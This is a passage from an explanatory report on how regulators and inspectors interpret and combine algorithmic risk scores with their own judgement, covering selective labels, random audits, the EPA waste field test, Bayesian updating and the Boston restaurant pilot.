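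It is more puzzling that people made more correct decisions with suggestions than without them, even when the reasoning was hidden. With only two options, suggestions that are right half the time are no better than a coin toss, so the suggestions themselves can't have been what helped. The level of certainty may have helped, if it tended to be lower for wrong suggestions. Or having a suggestion to check may have made people read the case more carefully.

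This is the most direct evidence here that visible reasons help people catch errors, but the two systems differed in kind as well as in transparency, which is an important flaw. The rules went wrong mainly because they missed exceptions or didn't fit the context, while the model went wrong because it had bad training data and couldn't make fine enough distinctions. People may have caught more of the rules' mistakes simply because they were more obvious. A cleaner experiment would test the same suggestions with and without the reasons.

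Experience mattered more than any of this. Without suggestions, the more experienced participants made four more correct decisions than the less experienced ones, while seeing the rules added 2.6 on average. Even with the rules, the less experienced participants did worse than the more experienced ones did unaided. If something similar holds for inspectors, a regulator can't expect explanations to make up for a lack of training.

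Participants also had to choose yes or no, and some gave up partly because they couldn't ask for more information. An inspector can usually get more information by phoning the business or looking in the council's files. An explanation may therefore be more useful in inspection than in the experiment, because it can show the officer which fact to check.

### More trust without better decisions

Other experiments have found that explanations raise trust without much evidence that the added trust is warranted. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested explanations of a predictive policing system, presented as text, charts or both, on retired police officers and members of the public. The combination made the retired officers trust the system more but didn't improve their decisions. None of the formats helped people trust the system to the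 right degree.

Members of the public seem easier to reassure. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) tested explanations for automated police advice to citizens in two experiments, the second with 1,005 people. Explanations of any form increased trust. The researchers suggest that people may respond to the effort of explaining, whatever the explanation contains. If so, a regulator that asks officers whether an explanation makes them trust a score more may learn only that they appreciate having one.

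The serious risk is that an explanation makes a bad score more convincing. Selten and colleagues cite a 2021 study by van der Waa and others in which explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect recommendations. They also cite earlier work in which explanations helped people spot an algorithm's mistakes. Both results are plausible, and which one occurs may depend on whether the reader can check the explanation against other information. For example, "Poor past rating: +1.10" sounds convincing to an officer who knows nothing about the business, until they open the file and see that the rating is from before a change of owner.

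This suggests that an explanation for inspectors should favour facts they can verify, with the date and source of each. For example, an officer can look up "Rating of 1 in March 2023, under the current owner".

### Testing whether officers understand a score

To find out whether its officers understand a score, a regulator would be safer setting tasks they can only do well by understanding it than relying on asking them. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) argue in *The Human Black-Box* that people have an illusion of understanding human decisions better than algorithmic ones. An officer may feel sure why a colleague put one café ahead of another, yet be unable to predict where the same colleague would put a third. An officer's feeling of understanding a model may be no more reliable.

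In a first task, the regulator shows officers a score and asks them to write one sentence describing the event whose probability it gives. The marker checks the sentence for the five parts of a target event, from the unit to the condition. "This café is 35% likely to be dangerous" gets a mark for the unit but for few, if any, of the other parts. A follow-up question can check whether officers understand the number by asking how many of 100 businesses with this score would fail, and how many of 100 businesses in general would.

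The next task is to predict how the score moves when a factor changes. For the takeaway with a score of 35%, the questions could be:

- The business turns out to be a sit-down café. Does the score rise, fall or stay the same? (It falls, to about 25%.)
- The owner starts closing at nine. What happens to the score, and does the kitchen get any cleaner? (The score falls to about 31%, but the kitchen is no cleaner for it.)
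- A neighbour tells the officer that the owner ran a dirty kitchen in another town. What happens to the score? (Nothing, because the model has no such factor. The officer has to take account of it separately.)

The second question identifies officers who mistake predictors for causes, and the third identifies those who think the model has all the information they have. Someone guessing at random on ten questions with three possible answers each has about a 2% chance of getting seven or more right, so a short test is enough to tell guessing from understanding.

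The hardest task, and the closest to the job, is spotting planted errors. The regulator corrupts some past cases, perhaps by swapping the business type, attaching another firm's violations, or showing the probability of compliance instead of the probability of failure. For each case, officers decide whether to use the score, set it aside or look something up. They should have their usual sources, since they can't notice a wrong rating without the file. The test uses past cases because a planted error in a live one could delay a visit to a dangerous kitchen.

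The test must include plenty of sound scores, and the regulator must count how many of these the officers reject. Suppose 10 of 40 scores are faulty. One officer rejects 8 of the 10 faulty scores and 3 of the 30 sound ones. Another rejects 8 of the 10 and 24 of the 30. Both caught 80% of the errors, but the second officer also rejected 80% of the sound scores, and so shows no ability to tell faulty scores from sound ones. An officer who accepts nearly all the scores, sound or faulty, has the opposite problem. Janssen and colleagues' design, in which half the suggestions were wrong, needs fewer cases but may put participants more on guard than they would be at work.

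The same test can show whether an explanation helps officers catch errors. The regulator randomly assigns officers to two groups, gives both groups the same cases, and shows the explanation to only one group. If the explanation raised the share of errors caught from 60% to 70%, detecting the improvement would take about 350 judgements of faulty scores in each group, or 18 officers with 20 faulty scores each. In practice it would take more, because one officer's answers tend to resemble one another. A national regulator or a group of councils could run a test this large, but it would be too much for a single council.

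Officers should take the test again after some months of using the score. Their understanding may improve with practice, but if the score has usually been right, they may also have stopped checking it.

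## Where a model's predictions can be trusted

A model can be right about most premises and still be unreliable for the one at the top of an officer's list. Suppose a council's model correctly predicts whether a takeaway will pass or fail 90% of the time, but manages only 50% for home bakeries. If the builders tested it on 950 takeaways and 50 home bakeries, its overall accuracy is

(950 × 0.90 + 50 × 0.50) / 1,000 = 88%

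An officer who is told that the score is "88% accurate" will trust it far too much for a home bakery. The model's builders can report accuracy separately for each type of business, but 50 home bakeries are too few to give a precise figure.

A risk score is most likely to mislead when the premises differ from those in the training data, when the information about them is out of date, when their owner or the rules have changed, or when the model was trained only on premises that someone chose to inspect.

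### Premises unlike those in the training data

A model scores any business entered into it, even one unlike any in its training data. When a council registers its first delivery-only kitchen, for example, a decision tree may give it the same score as late-opening takeaways. Nothing on the screen shows the inspector that the training data included no such kitchen. Displaying the number of similar past inspections beside the score would help inspectors notice this.

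Gaps in the data often come from policy. The US EPA expects inspectors to visit every large generator of hazardous waste (usually a site producing at least a tonne a month) once every five years. It has no such target for smaller generators. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Trends in Resource Conservation and Recovery Act State-Level Enforcement Data* (2026), inspectors visited 81% of the 6,827 large generators between 2020 and 2024. The 15 states that had permission to follow a different plan for at least a year averaged 65%. A model fitted to these records would have much less data on small workshops than on large chemical plants.

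Gaps in the data can also be related to who lives in a neighbourhood. *Automated Call for Action* (2026) cites a US water pollution initiative whose initial scope left out facilities in denser areas with higher shares of minority residents. If inspectors keep to a scope like that, a later model will have few inspection results from those areas to learn from.

### Out-of-date inputs

Even a model fitted last month may use old data about a particular business. Large US waste generators report their activities only every two years. The 2023 reports covered 2022, so a score based on them would rest on figures more than two years old by the time the 2025 reports arrived. If a plant had doubled its output in the meantime, its score would still be based on the earlier output.

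Model builders can give old records less weight. *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (2026) proposes this for past inspection results, and also proposes changing a restaurant's place in the queue when a worrying customer review appears. With a half-life of two years, for example, a violation from four years ago would count a quarter as much as a new one. England's Environment Agency wants its models to use live data and economic information that could point to insolvency, according to Envirotec's *Environment Agency to deploy AI to target waste crime and non-compliance* (2026). That seems sensible, because a waste firm running out of money may stop paying for proper disposal long before its inspection record gets worse.

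Missing information can make a site look safer than it is. A site may have no complaints because it is clean, or because its neighbours don't know where to complain. *Automated Call for Action* cites a national Chinese dataset in which the number of environmental complaints varied with local income and internet access, and inspectors could not verify about a quarter of the complaints.

### A new owner or new rules

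Sometimes a record is accurate but no longer helps the officer much. If the database attaches inspections to an address, a new owner inherits the previous owner's violations. If it attaches them to a company, a careless owner can get a clean record by forming a new company.

New rules affect every score at once. Singh and colleagues report that the Chicago food model was trained on data from September 2011 to April 2014 and tested on data from September and October 2014. When the city adopted its new food code in July 2018, the newest training inspection was more than four years old. Two autumn months were also a poor test of how the model would do in summer, which matters when most critical violations involve food temperature.

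Staff changes can be mistaken for the effects of a model. *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* lists inspector turnover as one reason the gains reported in Chicago can't be firmly credited to the model.

### When only chosen premises have outcomes

The hardest error to detect comes from outcomes that nobody recorded. A regulator has recorded outcomes, or labels, only for the premises it inspected, and officers don't choose those at random. Researchers call these selective labels, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) compares them to a long-standing problem in medicine. If doctors send only some patients for a definitive test, they can get a biased estimate of the first test's accuracy.

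A hypothetical council has 1,000 takeaways and 1,000 home bakeries. Its officers have visited 500 takeaways, chosen more or less at random, and 100 home bakeries, nearly all of which supply local shops that insist on a hygiene rating. These bakers are more careful than most, but the database does not record which bakeries supply shops.

| | Takeaways | Home bakeries |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail an inspection | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
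| Failed, among those inspected | 50 of 500 (10%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Would fail, among those not inspected | 50 of 500 (10%) | 195 of 900 (22%) |

A model fitted to the inspections scores takeaways at 10% and home bakeries at 5%. It therefore ranks takeaways first, although home bakeries are actually twice as likely to fail.

The usual test won't reveal the mistake. If the builders hold back half of the inspections for testing, they will find that about 5% of the held-back bakeries failed, just as the model predicted. The model looks calibrated only because the held-back inspections have the same gap as the training data.

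Five bakeries failed, 95 passed and nobody visited the other 900, so from the records alone, the number that would fail could be anything from 5 to 905. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines this situation, in which the people choosing the cases have information that the data lack, and can offer only partial conclusions. To get a single answer, it assumes that among premises with the same recorded factors, the choice of which to inspect is unrelated to the outcome, and that every kind of premises had some chance of an inspection. The council's data break the first assumption because bakeries that supply shops are more likely to be inspected and more likely to pass.

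Scores could also be too high if officers visited home bakeries only after complaints, because the bakeries they inspected would probably be worse than the rest.

Some outcomes are recorded even without an inspection. US employers report injuries whether or not anyone inspects them, so Johnson and colleagues had injury data for uninspected workplaces too, although some employers under-report.

### How scores shape the next data set

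The council has time for 500 visits next year. Its officers follow the scores and visit the remaining 500 takeaways, where they find 50 failures. This matches the 10% the model predicted, so everyone concludes that the model works. But 500 visits to uninspected bakeries would have found about 108 failures. When the builders refit the model, they have 1,000 takeaway inspections but only the same 100 bakery inspections, so the model still predicts a 5% failure rate for bakeries.

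A model can pass its test before launch and still develop problems once it is in use. *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (2020) shows this with simulations of repeated decisions, such as parole meetings. The simulated risk scores could pass standard validity tests and still have problems with accuracy and fairness, because those tests don't measure how one decision affects the next.

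The danger that low-scoring sites will get no new labels is smaller when scores decide only the order of visits. Kannan and colleagues make this point about Chicago, where inspectors eventually visit every food establishment. Other regulators can't visit every site. Under the US Clean Water Act, the EPA and the states oversee more than 300,000 facilities and can inspect fewer than 10% of them in a year, according to Stanford News (2018). The Environment Agency's plan to move away from routine, time-based inspections may find more violations, but it could also remove a source of labels for low-scoring sites.

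### Random inspections as a check

If the council spent 50 of its 500 visits on uninspected bakeries picked at random, it would expect to find about 11 failures, while the model predicts two or three. A gap that large would very rarely occur by chance. If the model had been right about bakeries, the council would have missed two or three failures that it could have found by visiting takeaways instead.

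A regulator can also choose the whole inspection list partly at random. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that always investigating the highest-scoring cases can prevent a model from ever reaching the right answer, however many cases it gets. It proposes choosing cases at random in proportion to their predicted probability, so that a case scored at 10% is twice as likely to be picked as one scored at 5%. In the invented council, about 237 of the 500 visits would then go to uninspected bakeries. Officers would find about 78 failures rather than 50, and the next model would have much better data.

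The regulator can't simply average the results of such visits, because high-scoring premises are over-represented. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) has a neat example in which outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a true average of 0.5, and the score predicts them perfectly. An auditor who checks everything scored above 0.5 and almost nothing below it gets an average near 0.75. The remedy is to give each case a weight:

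weight = 1 / probability of inspection

If the auditor checks one in ten of the low-scoring cases, the plain average of the checked cases is 0.70. Counting each checked low-scoring case ten times brings the average back to 0.5. This works only if the regulator records each site's chance of selection when it draws the list and officers visit every site selected. If an officer skips a randomly chosen bakery because it is probably fine, the original problem returns.

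The check also has to include low scores. In Washington, DC, a team modelled rat infestations using requests to the city's 311 service line, and worried that some residents were more likely than others to call. *A Cautionary Tail* (2018) reports that the city's rodent control team could manage 100 extra inspections. The researchers drew these from locations with predicted probabilities between 0.5 and 0.9, partly to avoid too many visits that found no burrows. This was a reasonable compromise, and the inspections could show whether the high scores were too high, but not how many infestations the model missed in places where people rarely call.

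*A note on efficient audit sample selection* (2021) describes how a regulator short of time can add cases to an existing, selective set until it better represents the whole population, instead of starting a random sample from nothing. The Dutch food safety authority has struggled with how to divide its visits between random and risk-based inspections. Its question prompted a master's thesis, *Towards an Assessment Framework for Inspection Strategies* (Ayaydın, 2023), which recommends combining the two but finds no single method that suits every inspectorate.

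### The EPA's hazardous waste field test

The best evidence on how a model performs beyond its selective records comes from a field test by the EPA and the University of Chicago's Energy & Environment Lab. Their model, separate from the DSSG model, predicts whether an inspection would find a severe violation of hazardous waste rules. *Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting* (Greenstone, 2018), a slide deck by the lab's director, describes an initial test on past data. The team fitted the model to records from 2000 to 2013 and used it to predict violations in 2014. It detected 50% more severe violations than the EPA's own targeting.

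Regulators were unconvinced by the model's test on past data, according to the UChicago Energy & Environment Lab's *Increasing Inspection Efficiency using Machine Learning*. They had good reason, since the test could use only sites that someone had chosen to visit. The study's abstract, *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?*, acknowledges that the model's data covered about 2% of sites and that the relevance of the test's estimate to the full population is unknown.

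The field test began with all the large generators eligible for inspection in a given year. The EPA selected its top choices, and the rest came from the model's ranking. Meckel (2019), in *Are Inspections Going to Waste?*, adds that the EPA's choices and the model's ranking each supplied half of the facilities and that the test ran for several years. Neither account mentions random selection, so sites were apparently inspected because the EPA or the model had ranked them highly. In the preliminary results, inspectors found severe violations at 22% of the EPA's choices and 40% of the model's.

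Several figures for the improvement are in circulation. ACT-IAC's *Enforcement Targeting* (2022), a short project summary from a US government technology group, gives 47%. The lab gives 82%, as does J-PAL's *Increasing the Efficiency of Climate and Air Quality Regulation through Machine Learning*, a project page from a research network that supports policy trials. They fit together like this:

| Increase | Evidence | Outcome | Source |
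|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Past data, early estimate | Severe violations | Greenstone |
| 47% | Not stated, but probably past data | Violations | ACT-IAC |
| 46% | Past data | Severe violations | *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* |
| 82% | Field test, early results | Serious violators | UChicago Energy & Environment Lab, J-PAL |
| 79% | Field test | Severe violations | *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* |

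The 82% matches the preliminary hit rates (40 / 22 ≈ 1.82), and Greenstone's slides round it to 80%. The 79% is probably the updated result, and it belongs with the 46% from the same abstract. All the field figures are relative increases in the share of inspections that found a severe violation. The UChicago Energy & Environment Lab's home page describes the result as "82 percent more violations", but that is a different claim because one site can have many violations. In the Inspector General's data, inspections that found any violation found five on average.

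If the EPA's own selections still led to severe violations at about 22% of inspected sites, a 79% increase would raise that rate to about 39% for sites the model chose. That is a large improvement, but inspectors would still find no severe violation at about six in ten of the model's sites.

One likely reason the model did better in the field than on past data is that the past data limited it to sites inspectors had already picked, whereas in the field it could choose from every eligible large generator. Selective labels had made the estimate from past data uncertain, and in this case it was too low. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) reports that a model for San Jose's housing inspectors showed a 30% gain in precision on past data, and that a four-month field trial in 2017 confirmed its predictive accuracy. These two successes don't show that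 another model will do as well in the field, particularly since regulators may be less willing to publish failures.

### What the field test leaves open

The EPA test provides direct evidence about sites that the model ranked highly and the EPA would have passed over, but none about low-ranked sites that the EPA would also have passed over. A low-scoring plant might be clean, or it might have a problem that neither the model nor the EPA's staff could detect from the records. A third group of sites, chosen at random, would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

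The results may not extend to smaller generators either, because the test covered only large ones. The 2% figure doesn't show how broad the training data was, because the abstract doesn't define "sites". The figure could refer to all sites that handle hazardous waste, or to the share of large generators that the EPA itself inspects each year. The EPA led 8% of the 8,800 inspections between 2020 and 2024, or about 140 a year, which is 2% of the 6,827 large generators.

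Greenstone projected that using the model nationwide would have found 214 additional severe violators in the 2017 fiscal year from the same number of inspections, calculated as 1,190 × (0.40 − 0.22). This assumes the model's hit rate would stay at 40% across all 1,190 inspections, but hit rates normally fall as inspectors work further down a ranked list. Many of the 1,190 inspections were probably not at large generators.

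The comparison was also with the EPA's choices of sites, but state agencies carry out most inspections of large generators and may choose better or worse than the EPA. It isn't clear from the published summaries whether inspectors knew if the model or the EPA had picked a site. Those who knew might have searched some sites harder than others.

The EPA has since begun using a model of this kind for large generators, according to National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026). The target of visiting every large generator within five years offers some protection against feedback, because inspectors also visit low-scoring sites. That protection is weaker in states that leave a third of their large generators unvisited.

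### What the officer should be told

An officer can't work out most of these limits from a score, so the regulator has to supply them.

- **The data cut-off.** This needs two dates: the last inspection used to fit the model, and the last update of the facts about this business. The officer can then check whether a new owner, a refit of the kitchen or a change in the law came later.
- **Groups on which the model does worse.** "Less accurate for home bakeries" is too vague to act on. "We tested this on 50 home bakeries, and it was right about 25" lets the officer see both how poor the results are and how few cases they come from.
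- **Missing inputs.** Software such as LightGBM produces a score even when some of the factors are blank. The screen should distinguish "no complaints received" from "no complaint data for this area", and "no past violations" from "never inspected".
- **The last independent check.** The officer needs its date, how the regulator chose the premises, how many officers visited, and what they found at low scores as well as high ones. The number matters even when the result is good: if 60 random visits to low-scoring premises find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5%. If the regulator has tested the model only on inspections that officers chose in the usual way, it should state that too.

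## Combining a score with field knowledge

An officer with a ranked list usually knows something about the businesses on it. That knowledge should change the officer's plans more if it concerns the risk and the model doesn't already have it.

Take a takeaway with a 10% chance of failing its next inspection. The officer might know any of these things about it:

- On Tuesday there was a smell of drains at the back door. The model has no such factor.
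- The takeaway got a poor rating last time. The model has already counted this.
- It is next door to a restaurant that the officer is inspecting this morning. The model predicts failures and takes no account of travel.

The smell is a reason to raise the estimate above 10%. The score already takes the poor rating into account and would have been lower than 10% without it, so the rating isn't a reason to raise the estimate. The location doesn't change the estimate either, but it may still be a good reason to visit today.

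Any of these could lead an officer to override the score, which means departing from the order or action it suggests. Only the smell is a reason to think the model's estimate is too low.

### The updating rule

The rule for adding a new fact to a probability is Bayes' theorem, and it is simplest in odds:

new odds = score's odds × multiplier

multiplier = chance of the observation at premises that fail / chance of the observation at premises that pass

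Both chances refer to premises with the same score. Suppose a takeaway has a score of 10%, and officers would notice a smell of drains at 30% of failing takeaways with that score and at 10% of passing ones. The multiplier is 30% divided by 10%, which is 3. A score of 10% equals odds of 1/9. Multiplying those odds by 3 gives 1/3, or a 25% chance of failing.

Counting premises gives the same answer. Of 1,000 takeaways with this score, 100 would fail and 900 would pass. Officers would notice the smell at 30 of the failing ones and 90 of the passing ones, so 30 of the 120 takeaways with the smell, or 25%, would fail. The takeaway has therefore moved well up the list, but it will still probably pass.

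Some observations lower the estimate. A colleague who visited about a licence last week may have seen a spotless kitchen. If a failing takeaway is half as likely as a passing one to look that clean, the 10% estimate falls to about 5%.

When the screen shows an additive explanation, officers can treat the observation as one more line in it. An observation that triples the odds adds 1.10 to the log-odds, as much as the poor past rating did in the earlier worked example.

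Officers rarely have figures like 30% and 10%, so the multiplier will usually be a guess. It still helps to estimate how many of 100 failing premises with this score would show the same sign, and how many of 100 passing ones would. Staff smoking by the back door may look bad, but if this is just as common at premises that pass, the multiplier is 1 and the smoking should not change the officer's estimate of the risk.

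The rule also requires a calibrated starting score. In the hygiene pilot example, the officer knew about the café owner's dirty kitchen across town, which the model's published inputs didn't cover. If that history is three times as likely at cafés that fail as at cafés that pass, it raises the probability of failure from 59% to 81%. But if the developers had balanced the training data between passes and failures, the actual starting probability would be about 9%, and the same history would raise it only to 23%.

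### Counting the same fact twice

The multiplier falls towards 1 as more of the observation finds its way into the score. Suppose somebody has complained about the takeaway, and complaints of this kind are three times likelier at failing premises:

| | Score on screen | Multiplier the officer uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has no complaint data | 10% | 3 | 25% |
| The model has this complaint | 25% | 1 | 25% |
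| The model has this complaint, but the officer adds it again | 25% | 3 | 50% (wrong) |

Partial overlap is more common. If the complaint was about a smell and the officer then notices it, the visit confirms the complaint and adds a little evidence. Among premises with such a complaint, an officer might be 1.5 times as likely to notice the smell at those that fail as at those that pass, which would raise the probability of failure from 25% to 33%.

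An officer needs a list of the model's factors and the date of the data to avoid double counting. The City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting* page mentions complaints to the city's 311 line among the information behind its forecasts. The manager who draws up Chicago's schedule from the scores and other knowledge could therefore count a complaint twice, depending on how the model uses complaints. If the model uses a count for the whole neighbourhood, the score would hardly reflect one complaint about one restaurant, so most of the multiplier for that complaint would still apply. The full multiplier would apply to a complaint that arrived after the last data update.

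Officers can also double count their own observations. Smelling the same drain on Tuesday and again on Thursday doesn't justify multiplying the odds by 3 twice, which would raise the 10% to 50%.

### Aims outside the score

Travel time affects the best order of visits, even though it doesn't change any restaurant's probability of failing. Suppose a distant restaurant has a 30% chance of failing and takes three hours to inspect, including the drive, while a nearby one has a 20% chance and takes an hour and a half. An officer who inspected only restaurants like the first would find a failure every 10 hours on average, compared with every seven and a half hours for restaurants like the second. The nearby restaurant should come first if the aim is to find as many failures as possible.

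An officer may also consider how overdue a visit is, how many people eat at a place, or how much harm a failure would do. It is better to keep these factors separate from the predicted probability of failure. An officer who puts a nursing home first because its residents are frail has made a sound decision, but would mislead colleagues by describing the home as likely to fail for that reason.

### The Boston restaurant pilot

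In early 2016, Boston tested how inspectors combine a list with their own judgement. The published account is *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024). The detailed figures here come from a 2022 draft with the same title by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues. An earlier draft, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (2019), names the city and has slightly different figures.

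Boston had 20 to 30 inspectors, who were supposed to visit every restaurant in their area at least twice a year but reached only 40% of them. Before each of four two-week periods, the head inspector asked them to rank restaurants in the order they planned to visit them. The city's data team then made two more rankings. One used only each restaurant's average number of past violations. The other came from a random forest fitted to past inspections and to data from the review site Yelp, such as ratings, review text and price range.

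The data team took the top restaurants from each ranking, typically 15 to 21, removed duplicates and shuffled the rest into a single list for each inspector. Managers asked inspectors to work down the list and described it as a "new way of doing inspections". They explained that the data team had used data to add restaurants more likely to have violations, but didn't mention an algorithm in case that put inspectors off.

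The lists contained 1,042 restaurants, more than inspectors could visit. They visited 361, and the pilot shows which restaurants they skipped.

The main analysis covers restaurants in at least one method's top 20. The city weighted minor violations at 1 point, critical ones such as fruit flies at 2, and direct risks of food-borne illness, such as poor refrigeration, at 5.

| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share visited | Average weighted violations, if visited |
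|---|---|---|---|
| Only the inspector | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Only the model with Yelp data | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
| Only the average of past violations | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| More than one method | 176 | 30% | 14.5 |

The restaurants picked by either algorithm had about five more points than those the inspectors picked, equivalent to one more violation of the most serious kind. Yet inspectors were only half as likely to visit the algorithms' picks as their own. The restaurants that more than one method had picked turned out to be the worst of all, but inspectors visited only 30% of them.

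The simple average did about as well as the random forest. But the margin of error on the difference is nearly 4 points either way, so the Yelp data could have helped a good deal or made things worse.

The restaurants that only one method had picked allow a rough estimate of how much the inspectors' choices reduced the points they found. Inspectors visited 228 of these restaurants and found an average of 8.0 points at each. The averages in the table imply that they would have found 8.8, or 10% more, if they had chosen 228 at random from the same group. The gain is small because most of the group were the inspectors' own picks. If they had visited all the algorithms' picks first, the average would have been 11.3, or 40% more. Both estimates assume that the unvisited restaurants were like the visited ones.

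That assumption may be wrong, because inspectors could have skipped the algorithms' picks that they knew to be clean, which would make the algorithms look better in the table than they were. Glaeser and colleagues checked whether inspectors had visited only the highest-ranked of the algorithms' picks, and found no sign of it. But this check can't rule out that inspectors chose well using information the rankings didn't include.

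The comparison may also be unfair to the inspectors. They had ranked restaurants by when they intended to visit, not by how many violations they expected, so their lists may already have taken travel into account. Recent complaints also provide information that an average of past violations lacks, but the pilot left out restaurants that had them because inspectors had to visit those urgently anyway.

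### Whether the overrides served other aims

When city staff later asked inspectors why they hadn't followed the list, the most common answer was that it didn't account for distance. The inspectors said they had tried to visit the closest restaurants while favouring those they thought most likely to have violations.

Distance probably doesn't explain most of the gap. In the records, inspectors often went next to a restaurant that was farther away than an unvisited one the algorithms had picked. This isn't conclusive, because always going to the nearest restaurant doesn't necessarily give the shortest route for the day.

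Glaeser and colleagues also tested whether inspectors were catching up on overdue visits. The restaurants that only inspectors had picked had gone an average of 181 days since their last inspection, compared with 165 for those picked using the simple average and 153 for those picked using the random forest. The difference is consistent with inspectors catching up, but it could easily be due to chance.

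The inspectors' picks also averaged fewer violations of the most serious kind, 1.1 against about 1.5 for each algorithm's picks, so inspectors weren't accepting fewer violations in exchange for more serious ones. (This comparison evidently covers a different set of inspections, because the weighted total for the inspectors' picks is 10.7 points rather than 6.8.) Judging by the number of Yelp reviews, the inspectors' picks weren't noticeably more popular either.

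The published abstract is slightly more favorable to the inspectors than the draft. Kim and colleagues conclude that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to consider other aims, but did not substantially improve on those aims overall.

Rules of thumb may explain some of the remaining overrides. People involved in the pilot said inspectors associated violations with chains, seafood restaurants, and older or cheaper places. The inspectors' picks had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the two algorithms' picks. Most other differences between the inspectors' and algorithms' picks were small.

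Neither algorithm took fairness into account, though a manager might well care about it. According to the 2019 draft, both algorithms were more likely than the inspectors to pick restaurants serving ethnic cuisine. An inspector could have resisted this on grounds of fairness, but there is no evidence that any did.

None of this tests how inspectors respond to scores that come with reasons. The inspectors got a mixed list without probabilities, and the draft doesn't mention any reasons given for individual entries. An inspector seeing an unfamiliar name couldn't tell whether a bad record or a run of angry reviews had put it there, so they couldn't judge what their own knowledge added. Inspectors could recognise the restaurants they had ranked themselves, and they mostly went to those. They might have responded differently to a list that gave "average of 14 points over the last four inspections"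 beside a name. Boston kept experimenting with targeting for a few years, then dropped it and returned to its old system.

### What inspection departments want from discretion

Other cities also leave the choice to inspectors. All 55 departments that Kim and colleagues interviewed gave inspectors considerable authority over which premises to visit. In the 2022 draft, which was based on 29 departments, more than 70% rated the importance of inspectors' discretion at 4 or 5 out of 5.

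The most common reason was that inspectors know the businesses. One manager said that inspectors know which places usually get good results and which usually get bad ones. This is a weak argument for overriding a score, because an average of past violations measures the same thing, and in Boston, choosing restaurants by that average turned up worse ones than the inspectors' own choices did.

Another manager gave a better example: restaurants near a baseball stadium get busier during the season and are more likely to let hygiene slip. A model fitted only to past violations would miss this. Its builders could add the game schedule, and the inspector's multiplier would then fall to about 1 because the score would already account for the games.

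Other managers talked about aims rather than predictions, such as having inspectors group visits by area or consider how serious a fault would be. One pointed out that a burger may sit out all day in a quiet restaurant but only 15 or 20 minutes in a busy McDonald's, so a temperature fault matters more in the quiet one. Two departments valued discretion partly because it protects inspectors from burnout.

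Most of the 29 departments weren't using data to set priorities. The main reason they gave was a lack of data or technical skill, although they all had records of past inspections, which is all Boston's simpler algorithm needed.

Inspectors in departments that had a tool often didn't look at it. One department reported that 39% of its 36 inspectors had never used the tool's recommendations and only four used them weekly. Mid-career inspectors were the most likely to have used them. Of the 15 with three to nine years' experience, 12 had done so, compared with 4 of the 7 newest and 5 of the 10 with more than 12 years. The sample is small, but a regulator should probably check whether inspectors saw a score before counting a different decision as an override.

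### Where discretion has helped and where it hasn't

Tax inspectors in Senegal were much better than an algorithm at choosing whom to audit. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which inspectors chose half of the country's annual audits and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm chose the rest. The algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 47% less evasion. They also didn't reduce corruption, although reducing it is a common argument for taking such choices away from officials. The researchers estimate that even a machine-learning model would have detected only moderately more evasion. They think the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data explain the results.

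A different tax experiment in Senegal had the opposite result. In *Discretion versus algorithms* (2026), Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr compared officials' valuations of properties in the capital with an algorithm's, using real estate assessors' valuations as the benchmark. The algorithm was more accurate and made the tax fairer, both between owners of similar properties and between owners of cheap and expensive ones. One plausible reason for the different results is that a census can record much of what makes a house valuable, whereas a firm that evades tax tries to keep the evidence out of the records. If so, officers' knowledge should be most useful to a regulator looking for things that businesses hide, such as illegal dumping.

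Peru's environmental enforcement agency tested an algorithm on a related decision, assigning cases to legal analysts. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) followed 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. Analysts finished about 40% of cases on time when managers assigned them, and the rate was 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm did. Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, but the algorithm did not match them this way. It had no data on how well analysts wrote or how reliable they were under pressure, which managers partly knew from working with them.

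The agency also randomly added suggested completion dates to some cases, which raised on-time completion by about 4 points, mainly where managers still assigned the work. The software therefore helped when it advised analysts but did harm when it replaced their managers' judgement. This evidence is about allocating staff rather than choosing sites. It also comes from a busy period when the agency had just hired dozens of temporary analysts, so managers' knowledge of who could do what may have mattered more than usual.

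### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

These experiments compare averages, but officers may differ a lot in how well they override. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) measured this for bail judges in a large US city. The judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. By law they may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. They receive a report with an algorithm's recommendation, its risk scores and the relevant risk factors, and they override the recommendation in 18% of cases.

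It would be unfair to compare the judges' results directly, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of overriding = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

If a judge released 80% of defendants, the researchers compared that with releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. The researchers could estimate it because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants.

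On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The roughly 10% who beat the algorithm also generally treated white and non-white defendants more equally.

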